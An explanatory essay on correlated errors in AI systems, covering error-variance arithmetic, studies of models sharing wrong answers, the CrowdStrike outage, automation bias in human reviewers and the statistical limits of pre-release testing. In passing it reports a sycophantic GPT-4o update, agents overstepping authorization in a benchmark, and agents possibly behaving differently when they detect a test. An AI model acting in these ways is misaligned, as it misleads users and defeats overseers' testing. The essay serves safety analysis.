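A million decisions a day with an error rate of one in 1,000 produce an average of 1,000 errors a day. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √999, or about 32, so nearly every day has between 900 and 1,100 errors. If ρ is 0.01, a correlation that would be hard to notice between any two decisions, the term in square brackets is about 10,001. The standard deviation is then about 3,160, which is 100 times as large.

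Even ρ does not determine how bad the worst days are. Each correlated pattern below has the same average and practically the same ρ.

| Pattern | Ordinary day | Bad day | How often bad days come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | About 1,000 errors | None to speak of | – |
| Frequent clusters, ρ = 0.01 | No errors | 11,000 errors | One day in 11 |
| Rare clusters, ρ = 0.01 | 900 errors | About 101,000 errors | One day in 1,000 |

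An organisation with enough staff to correct 2,000 errors a day would cope indefinitely if errors were independent. If errors came in rare clusters, it would cope for nearly three years on average, and everyone would think the system safe, until one day there were 50 times as many errors as its staff could correct. An audit that reported only the yearly average would not show which of these situations the organisation was in.

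### How often models make the same mistake

Copies of one model share all its weaknesses, but the randomness in their output, which Hägele and colleagues measured, keeps them from failing in exactly the same cases. Many people hope that competition between companies will produce models with different weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 350 models by counting how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

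| Collection of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

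These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so they aren't values of ρ, which depends on whether the models are wrong on the same occasions. Two models could fail mostly on different questions but give the same wrong answer on the few where both fail.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a legal benchmark from October 2026, found that when models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. When 15 models voted, the majority was right on 84.3% of questions. If the models had been independent and each right 80% of the time, the majority would have been right more than 99% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it. A law firm would have done better to use the best single model, which was right on 90.5% of questions,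 than to trust the majority, if it had known which model was best.

Some of this agreement may come from flawed tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had answered wrongly. On one question all 37 chose the same answer, and on six others 36 did. In some cases the models agreed because the test was flawed, so they may have been right and the answer key wrong. This could also explain part of Kim and colleagues' finding about accurate models. Two perfect models would be marked wrong only on questions with a faulty key, and they would give the same answer to all of those. Faulty keys are unlikely to explain the whole finding, since even weak models agreed far more often than they would by chance.

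Models also share habits on tasks that have no right answer. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 44 models from different companies to pick a word, four times each, and 27 of them chose "serendipity" at least once. Choosing the same word is not an error, but it suggests that rival companies' models are more alike than their separate brands imply.

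Correlated errors can hurt individuals even when the total number of errors stays the same. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every employer ranked people at random, only 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and careful human recruiters would all have rejected them too. But applying elsewhere doesn't help an applicant whom the models misjudge for a shared reason.

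### The CrowdStrike outage

A faulty software update on 19 July 2024 is an example of strongly correlated failure, though it involved neither an attacker nor a language model. CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs deep inside its customers' computers and receives frequent updates over the internet. That morning the company sent out a file that made Windows machines crash, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed appointments, and some broadcasters went off the air.

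CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not fix machines that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many by hand. About 97% were working again by 25 July. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. That is several times the $1 billion threshold for property damage in SB 53, though lost business is not the same as property damage, and the outage was well short of a global catastrophe.

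Those 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers. The damage was so great because Falcon's buyers tended to be large organisations with critical services. Computers running Apple's or Linux software didn't crash, so people could still use them to coordinate repairs. The episode supports warnings about concentration, since one ordinary mistake reached the whole world in an hour. But most of the damage was over within a week, which supports those who expect recovery.

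There has been a mild equivalent with language models. Gubailovsky recalls that after OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the chatbot began praising users' ideas, including plainly harmful ones. OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on users' immediate ratings in training, and withdrew the update within days. Everyone who used the new version was exposed to the same fault at once. Unlike a crashed computer, a flattering chatbot appears to be working, and withdrawing it does not undo decisions that people have already made on its advice.

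To measure how correlated AI errors are in real use, researchers would need dated records of harmful errors from many organisations, including the model and version each was using. If the daily totals varied about as much as they would if errors were independent, large simultaneous failures would seem less likely. Clusters of errors that followed updates, or that appeared in several companies' models at once, would be strong evidence that such failures are more likely. The records would have to cover years, because if clusters are rare, a shorter record might contain none and make the errors look independent.

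### Whether people catch the errors

Many companies respond to concerns about unreliable AI by promising that a person will check its work. Experiments suggest that these checks catch far fewer errors than people assume, especially when the AI is usually right.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists categorize breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The radiologists could see each scan and could have read it without the AI. When the suggestion was right, they chose the correct category about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right 45% of the time and inexperienced ones 20%.

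The same pattern appears with language models. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants who worked alone reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with access to GPT-4. The model is old, but the main finding is about how people respond to a plausible wrong answer, and nothing suggests that people have since become harder to convince.

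As AI models improve and make fewer errors, people checking their output may miss a larger share of the errors that remain. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. In 1,000 images, that means about 35 missed tools out of 500 when tools are common, and 3 out of 10 when they are rare.

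This result is partly reassuring when applied to AI. Errors became 50 times rarer and missed errors about 12 times rarer, so improvement still helped, but only about a quarter as much as the error rate alone would suggest. Checking an AI's work is harder than the volunteers' task in that the volunteers knew exactly what a tool looked like, but easier in that a person with time can compare a citation or figure with its source.

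Users also recall failures poorly. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 participants about a time an agent had let them down, and only about half described a specific failure. When the researchers then showed them descriptions of particular failures, many recognised ones they had not mentioned. Of those asked about excessive flattery or apology, for example, 81% had experienced it, but nobody had brought it up unprompted. A company that waits for complaints will therefore undercount its failures, even those its users noticed at the time.

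An AI model used to check another can miss errors that both make. Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades another, it marks their shared mistakes as correct, so it overrates models less accurate than itself. Asking the original model whether it is sure can also fail, because a sycophantic model tends to give the answer the user seems to want. Checks against outside sources, such as a court's database or a bank balance, don't share the models' errors.

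An organisation could measure how well its staff catch AI errors by planting some. A hospital might insert 200 known mistakes into AI-written summaries over a year, with a safeguard that removes any mistake before it reaches a patient, and count how many the staff catch. If organisations did this routinely and staff caught 95% of serious errors, even as errors became rarer, the ordinary-harm view would be much stronger. If the catch rate fell year after year, people would be losing the ability to correct AI, and the accumulative argument depends most on that step. The test would also have to track whether the errors staff caught were then corrected, since noticing a mistake in a record is useful only if someone corrects every copy.

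### What testing cannot establish

If people can't be relied on to catch rare errors, developers might try to prove before release that a system hardly ever makes them. Ordinary statistics limits how much they can prove. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independent of the others. Its chance of passing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, a tester needs so many clean trials that a system with rate p would have had only a 5% chance of passing them all:

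(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p.

A tester needs about 3 million trials without a failure to support the claim that a system's failure rate is below one in a million. One failure raises the number to about 4.7 million. A safe system can also fail the test. If its true failure rate were one in 10 million, it would have a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million trials.

AuthorizationBench consisted of 6,864 runs. Even if they had all tested a single system and it had never overstepped, the result would have supported only the claim that its rate was below about one in 2,300. A system that did a million tasks a day at that rate would overstep more than 400 times a day. At one in a million, it would overstep about once a day, which might be tolerable for sorting email but not for controlling infusion pumps.

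Inventing millions of realistic and truly different situations is much harder than finding the computing time for 3 million trials. At five minutes each, a thousand copies of an agent could finish the trials in ten or eleven days, but running one task 3 million times shows only how the agent handles that task. The results also need judging. AuthorizationBench's AI judge was accurate enough to estimate a rate of 19%, but a judge that sometimes misses a failure cannot confirm a rate of one in a million, however many trials it marks.

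CrowdStrike's failure illustrates the problem of unrepresentative tests. According to the company's analysis, it had tested this type of update, and several earlier files of the type had worked. But the July file was the first to actually use one field that the program on customers' machines could not supply. The software that checked the file beforehand was written on the assumption that the field would be there, so the file passed. More tests like the earlier ones would have raised confidence without finding the fault.

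A statistical guarantee also covers only the system that the developer tested. A new version of the model, a different set of tools or a longer session may change the failure rate, and developers now release new versions every few months. An agent that behaves differently when it detects a test would make the calculation invalid, because trials without failures would be evidence only of how it behaves during tests.

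Developers can learn more by releasing a system gradually. If a new version handles 1% of a million daily tasks, it gets 10,000 realistic trials a day, and a fault as common as CrowdStrike's would show up almost at once, with at most 1% of users exposed. Very rare failures would still take a long time to find. Collecting 3 million trials would take 300 days, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model. Any failure during these trials would also happen to a real person.

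Making the rarest and worst failures impossible works better than estimating how likely they are. If an agent has no permission to delete a database, nobody needs to run 3 million trials to learn whether it will, but someone has to check that no forgotten token, like the one in PocketOS's files, still grants that permission.
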